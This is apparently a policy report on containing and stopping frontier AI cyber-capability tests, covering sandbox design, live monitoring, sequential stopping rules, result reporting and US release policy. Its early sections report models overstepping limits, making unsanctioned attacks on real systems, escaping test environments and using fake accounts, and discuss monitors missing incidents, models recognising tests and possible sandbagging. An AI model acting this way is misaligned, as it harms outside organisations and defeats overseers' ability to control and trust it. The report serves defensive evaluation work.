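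Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, although the people in these experiments really were simulated, so the rate of attacks may not carry over to the outside world. Containment cannot depend on a model holding back once there are signs that its target is real. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

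### The disagreement over newer models

On 23 October, AISI published that investigation alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they differed on whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

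Anthropic had already made a case for training in September. In its replica of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning had also become less common across its released models. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but when it added more exercises in good behaviour to a model's training, biased reasoning fell on a test kept out of the training. Anthropic thought this might explain some of the improvement.

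If the newer models instead recognised the replica as a test of their restraint, the 30% rate could understate what they would do outside it. Anthropic's results do not rule this out. In every case where the newer models did something harmful in the replica, they had first stated that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world. As in ability tests, though, such awareness could raise or lower the rate.

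AISI's findings make it harder to tell from a model's statements whether awareness changed its behaviour. Those statements are a poor measure if the model often gives invalid reasons for believing that its targets are simulated. A better test would compare models that differ only in their training, in settings that range from obvious exercises to convincing copies of real systems. Anthropic's training experiment supplies the models for this comparison, but not the range of settings.

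Newer models do not always behave better. In AISI's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than the OpenAI models before it. An evaluator would be unwise to relax containment because a model is new. Even a 30% attack rate is far too high for a test with a route to real targets.

### What AISI changed

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to making three changes before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI had made all three, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

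The first was tighter control of internet access. AISI had planned to build detailed network restrictions into its cyber ranges and to allow internet access only when there was a reason for it, not by default. The second was live monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions. The third was a review of how AISI designs evaluations, since its designers now have to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond what it is allowed to do. AISI also planned extra checks that each task is correctly described and can be solved by the intended route.

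This completed only the first phase of the work. AISI could resume most, but not all, of its evaluation activity. By August it had also begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and was discussing with METR the scope of an independent review. AISI's list of publications up to 26 October includes no such review. METR has also agreed with Anthropic to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

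An evaluator that has to stop its riskiest tests for two months because of poor containment may also miss the model that most needs them. The pause covered the weeks in which OpenAI finished and released GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. AISI still tested Astra's tendencies in simulation before release.

### A containment procedure

In November, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published guidance for tests of this kind in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). The guidance recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, limiting permissions, using logins that staff can quickly revoke, and testing the emergency shutdown. The procedure below combines this advice with AISI's changes and some proposed steps that follow from the incidents, such as checking the connection from inside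 and giving the agent a way to quit.

| When | Step | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Before | List how the agent could misuse its tools, logins and network | None |
| Before | Close the internet, and put copies of the necessary tools and manuals inside the sandbox | The agent cannot look things up or use outside services, as an attacker could |
| Before | Try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox | None |
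| Before | Give fictional targets names that no real organisation uses | Slight, though an odd name may suggest a test |
| Before | Have a person or program solve the task by the intended route | None |
| Before | Tell the agent which systems are in bounds, and give it a way to quit | The agent has a reminder that this is an exercise, and may give up early |
| Before | Use few permissions and short-lived logins | A login may expire during a long run |
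| Before | Rehearse the emergency shutdown | None |
| During | Watch commands and network traffic live, with the power to block them | A false alarm may stop a legitimate attempt |
| During | Keep each run separate from the others | Agents cannot work as a team across runs |
| During | Keep someone on duty who can stop the test | None, but long runs need night shifts |
| After | Revoke logins, isolate the machines and save the records | None |
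| After | Search every run for out-of-scope actions, including runs that failed | None |
| After | Tell the developer, anyone affected and other evaluators about any incident | None |

Most of these steps take staff time but barely reduce the test's realism, if at all. Cutting off internet access is the main exception. An evaluator can estimate how much this matters by checking records of earlier tests with open access and counting how many successful runs used the internet for anything except downloading tools. If few did, local copies of those tools should preserve most of the score. If many did, the evaluator could allow a short list of outside services through a gateway that records every request, and should report the restriction with the result.

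Even an approved service can leak information. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran an experiment with an agent in its own sandbox, warned that agents could include sensitive information in requests to such services. The agent also worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, partly from what it knew of AISI's work. AISI reported that the agent identified the institute by name and inferred a human operator's identity, despite initial countermeasures. A tightly closed environment may therefore be easier to recognise as a test. Removing staff names, project names and other traces of the evaluator from the sandbox would help prevent both leaks and recognition.

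A sandbox also has to withstand an agent that attacks it, as the Hugging Face incident showed. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of sandboxes. Before trusting its usual sandbox to hold a new model, an evaluator could run such a test on the model inside a second layer of isolation. This would not make the main test less realistic.

In the safest arrangement, which AISI used for Astra, language models simulate everything outside the agent. But another model's output determines whether each attack works, so success in the simulation is poor evidence that the attack would work on real software. Full simulation suits tests of what a model tends to do, but evaluators still need real software on a closed network to measure ability.

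Written limits help with some models. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to deter. The Australian guidance cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, so evaluators should use written limits in addition to a closed network, not instead of one. Written limits could also lower the score if they rule out methods that a real attacker would use. The evaluator can avoid this by restricting which systems the agent may attack but not how it attacks them.

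A monitor's effectiveness depends heavily on what it reads. When Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught its incidents, its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A rule that blocks all traffic to addresses outside the range is more dependable here because no argument by the model can change it.

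A blocked action also affects the score. Suppose a model attempts a task 20 times. It succeeds eight times and fails seven times, and the monitor stops the other five runs. Its success rate is 40% if the stopped runs count as failures and 53% if the evaluator leaves them out, and it could have been as high as 65% if all five had succeeded. The evaluator should report the number of stopped runs separately, or a strict monitor will make the model look less capable than it is. Some blocked actions should end the whole test, under rules both sides wrote in advance.

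The most useful record after a run may be a log of every outside connection, kept on a machine the agent cannot reach. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts for signs of internet access because it did not know which runs had been online. With a complete connection log, an evaluator could identify those runs and have people read the transcripts the same day.

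## Deciding when to stop

Testing for a dangerous capability has no natural end, so evaluators have to decide when to stop. They stop when the model has clearly passed the threshold, when further testing is unlikely to find the capability, when the test has become unsafe, or when time or money has run out. Unless the developer and the evaluator write down beforehand what would end the test, either can stop it whenever it suits them.

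### What each kind of stop shows

| Reason for stopping | What the evaluator may conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold clearly passed | The model has the capability in at least one set-up | How much more it can do |
| Capability unlikely to be found | A stated amount of effort did not draw it out | Whether more or different effort would |
| Test unsafe | What the completed runs show, and anything the incident itself revealed | What the remaining runs would have shown |
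| Out of time or money | What the completed runs show | Whether the model has the capability |

Evaluators need the fewest runs when a model clearly passes a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a formula for how much a success raises the odds that the model has the capability. If the test has a 1% chance of producing a false success, one reproduced success multiplies those odds by about 100. So once the evaluator has ruled out a leaked answer and repeated the success, further runs mainly show how reliable the model is.

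Stopping a test for safety reasons interrupts the measurement, but the incident that prompted the stop may still show what the model can do. For example, OpenAI's agents showed real hacking ability when they escaped their test environment, regardless of their scores up to that point.

A test that ends because time or money ran out does not show that the model is safe, so the evaluator should report that it has not ruled out the capability. The developer should then either allow more time or treat the model as over the threshold. OpenAI did much the same in August 2026, when it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. Without this default, a developer could get a reassuring result by shortening the test.

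### Interim looks in drug trials

Drug researchers often check the results of a trial before it ends, so that patients do not keep taking a harmful or useless drug. Each of these interim looks is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how fast the risk grows when two treatments are in fact equally good and researchers use the usual 5% significance level at every look:

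| Equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false alarm | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Pocock applied the rule for five looks to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last look, the difference was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1.6% level the rule required, so Pocock judged the result interesting but inconclusive.

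Researchers can also use different limits at different looks at the data. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes two common schemes. With five looks, Peto's limits require significance at the 0.1% level for the first four and 5% at the last. The O'Brien-Fleming limits start very strict and end near 4%. Both schemes are stricter for early results, which vary widely because they are based on few patients.

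Clinical trials have stopped early under such rules. A Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove clots after a stroke was meant to enroll 690 patients, but it stopped enrolling after the first 174 had completed follow-up, because the benefit had already crossed the threshold for stopping. Another stroke trial, of intensive blood sugar control, stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients. About 21% of patients in each group had done well, and enrolling the rest was unlikely to reveal a difference.

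People outside the trial team often review a clinical trial's interim results. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes committees that the company sets up but that should be independent of it. Each committee works under a written charter, which should be in place before it first reviews the results. It is often the only group that sees the accumulating results for each treatment, and it recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency research without patients' consent, but FDA strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious harm.

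FDA also notes that committees usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. AI evaluators should likewise require less evidence to conclude that a model is dangerous than to conclude that it is safe. The main risk of stopping a drug trial for futility is losing a treatment that might have worked, but stopping a capability test because further testing seems unlikely to find anything may lead to the release of a dangerous model, so this decision needs the strictest rule.

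Keeping interim results secret, as in a clinical trial, only partly suits AI testing. Pocock advised withholding them from the doctors in a trial, since an interesting early difference could change how they behave. Similarly, a developer that watched a model's running score could press the evaluator to stop when the score looked favorable. But the developer also needs early warning of danger so that it has time to strengthen the safeguards. One compromise is to tell the developer immediately if the model crosses a threshold or a safety incident occurs, and to withhold all other scores until the stage ends.

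### What a few runs can show

Many agent tests consist of only ten runs or so. If a model succeeds on a proportion *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of failing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound after *n* straight failures is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This gives 26% for ten failures and about 5% for 60. For larger numbers of runs, the result is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

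Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs when it first completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step range. That is an observed rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval spans about 7% to 65%. On that evidence alone, the model's true success rate might have been very low or well above half.

The usual textbook method, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and is unreliable with so few runs. After zero successes in ten, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several methods on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 items and found that only the Wilson interval and Bayesian intervals were reliable at small sizes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson's method for pass-or-fail tests. For three successes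 in ten, Wilson's method gives 11% to 60%. An "exact" method, which errs on the side of caution, gives the wider interval of 7% to 65%.

These bounds hold only if the evaluator fixed the number of runs beforehand. Suppose instead that it checks the results after every run and stops as soon as the 95% upper bound falls below 30%. It would stop after nine failures in a row, at run 14 with one success, at run 19 with two, or at run 24 with three. A model whose true success rate is 30% should pass at most 5% of the time, but with these repeated checks its chance of passing by run 24 is about 9.5%. Repeated checks in a drug trial likewise make a useless drug more likely to look effective.

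### Checking after every run

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem for quality control in wartime factories with the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator chooses two success rates, one low enough to tolerate and one high enough to count as dangerous. After each run, the evaluator calculates how much more likely the results so far are under the dangerous rate than under the tolerable one.

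Take 5% as the tolerable rate and 30% as the dangerous one. A success is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 times as likely at the dangerous rate, and a failure is 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.737 times as likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the ratio is

*L* = 6^*s* × 0.737^*f*

The evaluator also chooses a false alarm rate, *α*, and a miss rate, *β*. A false alarm means reporting the capability when the true rate is 5%, and a miss means ruling it out when the true rate is 30%. The rule is then:

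- if *L* is at least (1 − *β*) / *α*, stop and report the capability
- if *L* is at most *β* / (1 − *α*), stop and rule out the dangerous rate
- otherwise, do another run.

With both error rates at 5%, the limits are 19 and 0.053. *L* is 0.064 after nine straight failures and 0.047 after ten, so the test stops after the tenth.

A miss is more serious than a false alarm because no later stage can correct it. A false alarm leads to more testing or to safeguards that the model did not need, and a later stage can correct that. It therefore makes sense to accept a false alarm rate of 10% to get a miss rate of 1%. The limits become 9.9 and 0.011, and the test stops after fifteen straight failures. The five extra runs are worthwhile because the miss rate falls to a fifth of what it was.

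An evaluator can work out the stopping points for this stricter test in advance and needs no statistics on the day:

| Successes so far | Report the capability if the last success came by | Rule out the 30% rate at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Run 15 |
| 1 | – | Run 22 |
| 2 | Run 6 | Run 29 |
| 3 | Run 13 | Run 36 |

For example, a model that succeeds on runs 2 and 5 has passed. If it succeeds on run 4 but fails all the other runs, the evaluator has to continue through run 22.

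A test with a fixed number of runs would need 30 to achieve the same error rates. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test averages about 19 runs if the true rate is 5% and 7 if it is 30%. The real averages are somewhat higher, because a single success can push *L* well past the limit. *AgentAssay* (2026), which uses Wald's test to check whether an AI agent has got worse after a change, finds a similar reduction in runs. In its example, a fixed test needs about 109 runs, while the sequential test averages 52 if the agent has not got worse and 34 if it has.

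Wald's test has no maximum length. With independent runs it is certain to end eventually, but it can take a long time. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that the lack of a maximum may be why few drug trials use the test, though it overstates the problem for independent runs when it says a trial might never end if the true effect lay between the two hypotheses. The evaluator can set a cap of, say, 40 runs, and if the test reaches the cap without a decision, the result is "not ruled out".

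The two rates matter more than the error limits. A model that succeeds on 10% of its runs will fail fifteen in a row about one time in five. Rates of 5% and 30% may suit an attacker who gets only one attempt, but they are far too high for one who can retry hundreds of times. Testing 1% against 10% with the same error limits takes 48 straight failures.

### What the numbers leave out

All of these calculations apply only to this version of the model on one set of tasks, with the tools, prompts and budget used in the test. They do not set an upper limit on what the model can do. In the 20-day example, the model solved one of 20 tasks before an engineer repaired a tool and nine afterwards. Even a correct interval around the first result would have described only the model with the broken tool, so it would not have helped evaluators judge the danger.

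The runs may also be less informative than their number suggests. Sixty failures could come from one run on each of 60 tasks, or ten runs on each of six. In the second case, the 5% bound applies only to the average over the six tasks, and the bound for each individual task is 26%. The runs are also not independent if the model is sandbagging.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows how much the quality of the attempts matters. In an invented example, a skilled red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide the same evidence if a dangerous model gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05%. Nobody knows the real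 success rates of a given red team, but the example suggests that an evaluator with a week left should usually spend it on a better attempt rather than on more runs of the old one.

### When to end elicitation

The statistics therefore depend on a judgment they cannot make, which is whether the evaluator has tried hard enough. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* sets the aim of testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, but an evaluator has no way of seeing where that limit is. It can only notice that its efforts have stopped helping. A workable rule, proposed here, would end elicitation when all of these are true:

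1. The positive controls (an older model or a human expert, and an easier task) have worked.
2. The evaluator has tried every method on a list agreed beforehand, such as better tools, other prompts and settings, several copies of the model working together and, where access allows, fine-tuning.
3. Someone has read a sample of the failed runs and found few that failed for a reason the evaluator could fix.
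4. A larger token budget no longer raises the score.
5. Three rounds of improvement in a row have gained less than an agreed amount on the practice tasks, and someone new to the project led at least one of them.

The evaluator brings in a newcomer in case the team has stopped making progress only because it has run out of ideas. Small gains are also hard to detect. If the evaluator tries two set-ups with 100 runs each, and the model succeeds about half the time, the difference between the scores has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A round of work that appears to gain nothing may therefore have raised the success rate by ten points. Using the same tasks for both set-ups narrows the margin, and evaluators can often see an improvement in the records of the runs before it appears in the score.

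After the last round, the evaluator freezes the set-up and runs the sequential test on tasks it has set aside. If the model passes the threshold during elicitation, the rule no longer applies, and the evaluator can stop once it has verified the successes. If the money runs out before all five conditions hold, the evaluator has to report that it ran out of money and cannot say that the capability was unlikely to be found.

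### Sequential methods for AI tests

Researchers published several sequential methods for AI evaluation in 2026, mostly to save computing. Pilditch, who works at the AI Security Institute, presents the one closest to government testing in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026). The institute's free software, optstop, updates an estimate of the model's success rate as results come in. By default, it stops when the estimate is precise to within about 2.5 percentage points either way, or when more data adds almost no precision.

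Pilditch compared full evaluations of about 2,000 trials with the results optstop would have reached by stopping early. Stopping early would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The evaluations tested knowledge, mathematics and writing with short answers, so they provide little evidence of how optstop would perform on ten long runs in a cyber range.

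To help measure rare abilities, Optstop treats its interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, which keeps the test going. At the default setting, this adjustment doesn't apply to a model with a 3% success rate, although that rate is high enough for an attacker who can keep trying. In one set of simulations, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch acknowledges this and warns that an interval narrow enough to satisfy the stopping rule may still miss the true rate.

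*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts Pocock's limits from drug trials. It lists several reasons to stop, including that evaluators are confident the score has crossed a threshold or that a meaningful difference has become unlikely. For deciding on release, crossing a threshold is a better stopping rule than precision, because an evaluator doesn't need to know whether a model succeeds 60% or 70% of the time if the threshold is 30%. But the method needs enough data for the normal approximation to hold, and the paper's experiments started with hundreds of samples. The paper also allows stopping when more samples no longer make the estimate much more precise ("diminishing returns"). That doesn't justify ending elicitation, because a precise estimate from a badly prompted model still understates its capability.

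Neither method suits a red team that chooses each attempt based on the last one. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) developed one that does in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each result, against the claim that the model performs well enough on every sizeable group of inputs. If the claim is true, no betting strategy has an expected profit, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every result, change tactics, and reject the claim whenever the stake reaches 20. In some experiments, 20 observations were enough to reject the claim.

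This would suit safeguard tests, where "performs well enough" could mean that the model refuses dangerous requests. Zhou and colleagues also test the opposite claim, that the auditor's strategy will find a weakness. Rejecting that claim shows that the model passed this audit, but it shows that the model is robust in general only if the strategy would eventually have found any existing weakness. A red team can rarely know whether it would have.

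*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models read price charts, uses a similar betting method that stays valid even if testing stops because "the budget ran out". This protects the evaluator from a false alarm, but it does not make an unfinished search evidence of safety.

### Whether evaluators publish their stopping rules

Evaluators publish some of their testing rules. The AI Security Institute's 2024 plan describes what triggers a heavier round of testing. METR has published a template for developers that covers when to rule a capability out, and an example protocol for testing whether models pose risks by acting autonomously (METR, 2024). But no outside evaluator seems to have published a pre-release test's results together with the rule it used to end that test. Evaluators usually report how many runs they did, but not why they stopped there.

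Existing guidance does little to fill this gap. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, leaves out safeguard tests and problems specific to agent tests, and refers readers elsewhere. In early 2026, NIST asked for comments on draft guidance for testing language models in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, praises the draft for covering agents' budgets and stopping conditions for open-ended tasks. Those conditions seem to concern when a single run ends, not when to end the testing. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators register their plans before they start, and a stopping rule would fit naturally in such a plan.

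Drug trials were once in a similar position. In Pocock's survey of cancer trials from the 1970s, 22 of the 38 researchers who answered had no stopping rule. Today *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, includes an item on interim analyses and stopping guidelines. AI evaluators could adopt the same item without waiting for a regulator.

### A stopping-rule template

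Security testers agree on limits before they attack a client's systems. tairc's *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* suggests that AI evaluators do the same, and points to a template NIST published in 2008. The version below is a proposal for a cyberattack test and uses the stricter sequential test. The evaluator and developer would fill in their own numbers and attach it to the contract.

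| Trigger | What happens at once | Who decides | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold passed:** two verified successes by run 6, or three by run 13 | Stop these runs, tell the developer the same day and go on to the next stage | Lead evaluator, after a second person has read the runs | Someone finds a leaked answer or a scoring error |
| **Capability unlikely to be found:** elicitation has ended under the agreed rule, and the model then fails 15 runs in a row | Stop, and record the set-up and the upper bound | Lead evaluator and an independent reviewer | A new version of the model, a much better tool, or a fault in the test |
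| **Test unsafe:** any contact with a system outside the range, a leaked login, or a failure of live monitoring | Cut the network, stop every run that uses the same set-up and save the records | Anyone on duty, without asking | The evaluator has found and fixed the cause, tested the fix, searched earlier runs and told anyone affected; the independent reviewer agrees |
| **Out of time or money:** the agreed date, the spending limit or 40 runs | Stop, and report "not ruled out" | The contract | More time or money, or a new plan |
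| **Test faulty:** an older model fails a task it used to solve | Pause, and leave out the affected runs | Any evaluator | The older model succeeds again |

Stopping a test should be easier than restarting it. The person on night shift may be the only one who sees an agent contact a real company, and should not have to wake a manager before cutting the connection. Restarting is less urgent, and the team running the test is under pressure to resume, so someone outside the team should make that decision. The AI Security Institute, for example, halted its tests within an hour of an alert in July 2026 but took about two months to restart most of them.

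The independent reviewer has much the same job as a monitoring committee in a drug trial. For a test that lasts a few weeks, one or two people on call would be more practical than a committee. The FDA suggests that an independent monitor could oversee a short trial if a full committee would be too slow. The reviewer should have no stake in the launch and should not have built the test.

The developer also needs the power to halt a test, for instance if it learns that someone has stolen the evaluator's login. But it could misuse that power to cut the evaluator's testing time. The contract can prevent this by adding the days lost in any halt to the end of the evaluator's access, even if that delays the launch.

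## Reporting the results and deciding on release

After testing, the evaluator has to write up the results so that outsiders can judge them. Manheim writes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that readers first need to know "what exactly was done, by whom, how, and what were the outputs", and that many AI companies do not publish enough to tell them. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading an AI evaluation as scientists read each other's papers, asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports.

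### What a report should contain

No rule prescribes the full list below. It is a proposal that draws together the points on which earlier results turned out to depend.

| Item | What the evaluator should state | Mistake this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and which safeguards were on | Applying the result to a different model |
| Access and time | What the developer provided, for how many working days, and what it refused | Taking a hurried look for a thorough one |
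| Elicitation | Tools, prompts, token limit, any further training, and whether the positive controls worked | Taking a badly run test for a weak model |
| Runs | The number of tasks, the attempts at each, and the runs that a fault or monitor cut short | Treating ten attempts at six tasks as 60 separate tasks |
| Uncertainty | An interval, or an upper bound if the model never succeeded | Reading no successes as no chance of success |
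| Stopping reason | The rule agreed beforehand, and which part of it ended the test | Taking "we ran out of time" for "we found nothing" |
| Redactions | What kind of material is missing, who asked for its removal, and whether it affects the conclusion | Assuming that the public version contains all the evidence |
| Conclusion | Whether the evaluator thinks the model crosses the threshold, and how sure it is | Leaving the developer to interpret the scores |

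The invented model in the 20-day example failed all ten runs against a well-defended network. Reporting that "the model cannot attack well-defended networks" would claim far more than the test showed. A better statement would be: "The helpful-only version failed all ten runs against one simulated network, with 100 million tokens per run and no human help. In this set-up we can rule out a success rate above 26% with 95% confidence. The schedule allowed only ten runs, and we do not conclude that the model lacks the ability." A developer could not easily use this statement to advertise the model as safe.

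The evaluator's conclusion should be about what the model can do. The developer is responsible for the release decision, which also depends on the safeguards, the intended users and the benefits. The developer should publish its response to each finding so that readers can see whether the test changed anything.

### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol covers several of these items well. METR named the two versions it received and listed what OpenAI supplied with them, including the model's raw reasoning. Because one version lacked guardrails, readers can mostly rule out refusals as the reason the model failed a task. The list also shows that METR's access did not include fine-tuning.

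METR was also open about uncertainty. It published all three time horizon estimates and told readers not to rely on any of them.

METR gave reasons for its conclusion that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. Those reasons show that the conclusion depends less on METR's own measurements than a casual reader might assume, so someone who distrusts the scores OpenAI supplied can decide how much to discount it. Without the reasons, that reader could only have accepted or rejected METR's judgment as a whole.

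The report is weaker in two respects. METR, like other outside evaluators, does not seem to have published the rule that ended its tests. OpenAI also had to approve the text. METR disclosed this, so readers know that something might be missing, but not what. Apollo Research and Transluce later got better approval terms from OpenAI.

### Why access alone proves little

Developers often present outside access as a reason to trust them. After leading companies promised evaluators employee-like access in September 2026, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, considered how to make sure the results would be useful. As the title suggests, the promise of access alone should not reassure anyone.

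Access determines what an evaluator can examine, but better access helps only if the evaluator uses it to make the test more likely to reveal a dangerous ability. Suppose two evaluators have the same access to a model for a month. One reruns old benchmarks, and the other builds a new test that the model would probably pass if it were dangerous. If neither finds a dangerous ability, the developer could announce both projects in identical words, but only the second gives much reason to believe that the model lacks one.

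Evidence must also bear on a specific claim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers is premature, because companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra is writing about loss of control, where the science is weakest. In cybersecurity, a developer can already make a checkable claim, such as that its model succeeds on fewer than 5% of runs in a particular cyber range. Auditors could start with claims of that kind.

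For now, outsiders often learn that there is something to check only if developers disclose it. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with reporting that their models had compromised other organisations' systems during tests. But nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

### Who can act on a result

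An outside evaluator can warn the developer and, as far as its contract allows, the public, but it cannot stop a release. Governments have different powers, most of which do not depend on an outside evaluator's findings.

| Who | What they can do about a dangerous model | Can they stop its release? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Improve the safeguards, restrict who gets the model, or delay | Yes |
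| Outside evaluator | Report the danger, or decline to give an opinion | No |
| British government | Test by agreement through AISI, and publish | Not through AISI |
| US government | Test by agreement; use export controls | Not under the June 2026 order, but it has used export controls to get models withdrawn |
| European Commission | Demand information, evaluate the model, restrict it, impose fines | It does not approve models in advance, but can restrict them on the EU market |
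| California | Penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety policy | No |

### The US order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up a voluntary procedure. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

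The 30 days come before a limited release to partners rather than the public launch, so officials could see a covered model well before most customers. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 business days in the EU Code of Practice, but the American figure is a maximum and the European one a minimum. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a rejected May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted to cut that to 14.

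The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The order also does not specify what happens if officials find that a model is dangerous. It gives them no power to refuse its release, and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance".

The order gave officials 60 days to design the details. In early August, the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not publish the framework, as The Next Web reported. The benchmark and threshold are classified. An official said that although the framework itself is not classified, the government would not necessarily "broadcast" it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies, which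 also include Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, can see the final version.

Trump's AI framework lets companies submit closed models, which run on the developer's own servers, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But it expressly does not restrict open models once a developer has released them. Testing these models before release is especially valuable because the developer cannot recall them afterward. One expert Axios interviewed thought the exemption could also help Chinese developers of open models.

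The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government responded in September with 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest redacted. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

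A further criticism is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and standing to catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while government agencies still make the final decision. These centres have secure premises and take no money from AI developers. But they depend on government contracts, so they would be better able to resist pressure from a developer than from the Defense Department.

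### The action against Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government acted against two models without using the voluntary procedure. The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which made the company withdraw both. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the action to concern about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit.

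If a developer and a government have not agreed which jailbreaks are serious enough to block a release, they can reach different verdicts on the same one, and that disagreement is hard to settle after launch. Officials had also done little to prepare. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told *Politico* that the government had not hired the experts it needed and called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

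OpenAI was the next developer to launch a leading model. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes that OpenAI said the government had asked for this, but that it did not want such a process to become the permanent norm. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July. A week later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch for OpenAI.

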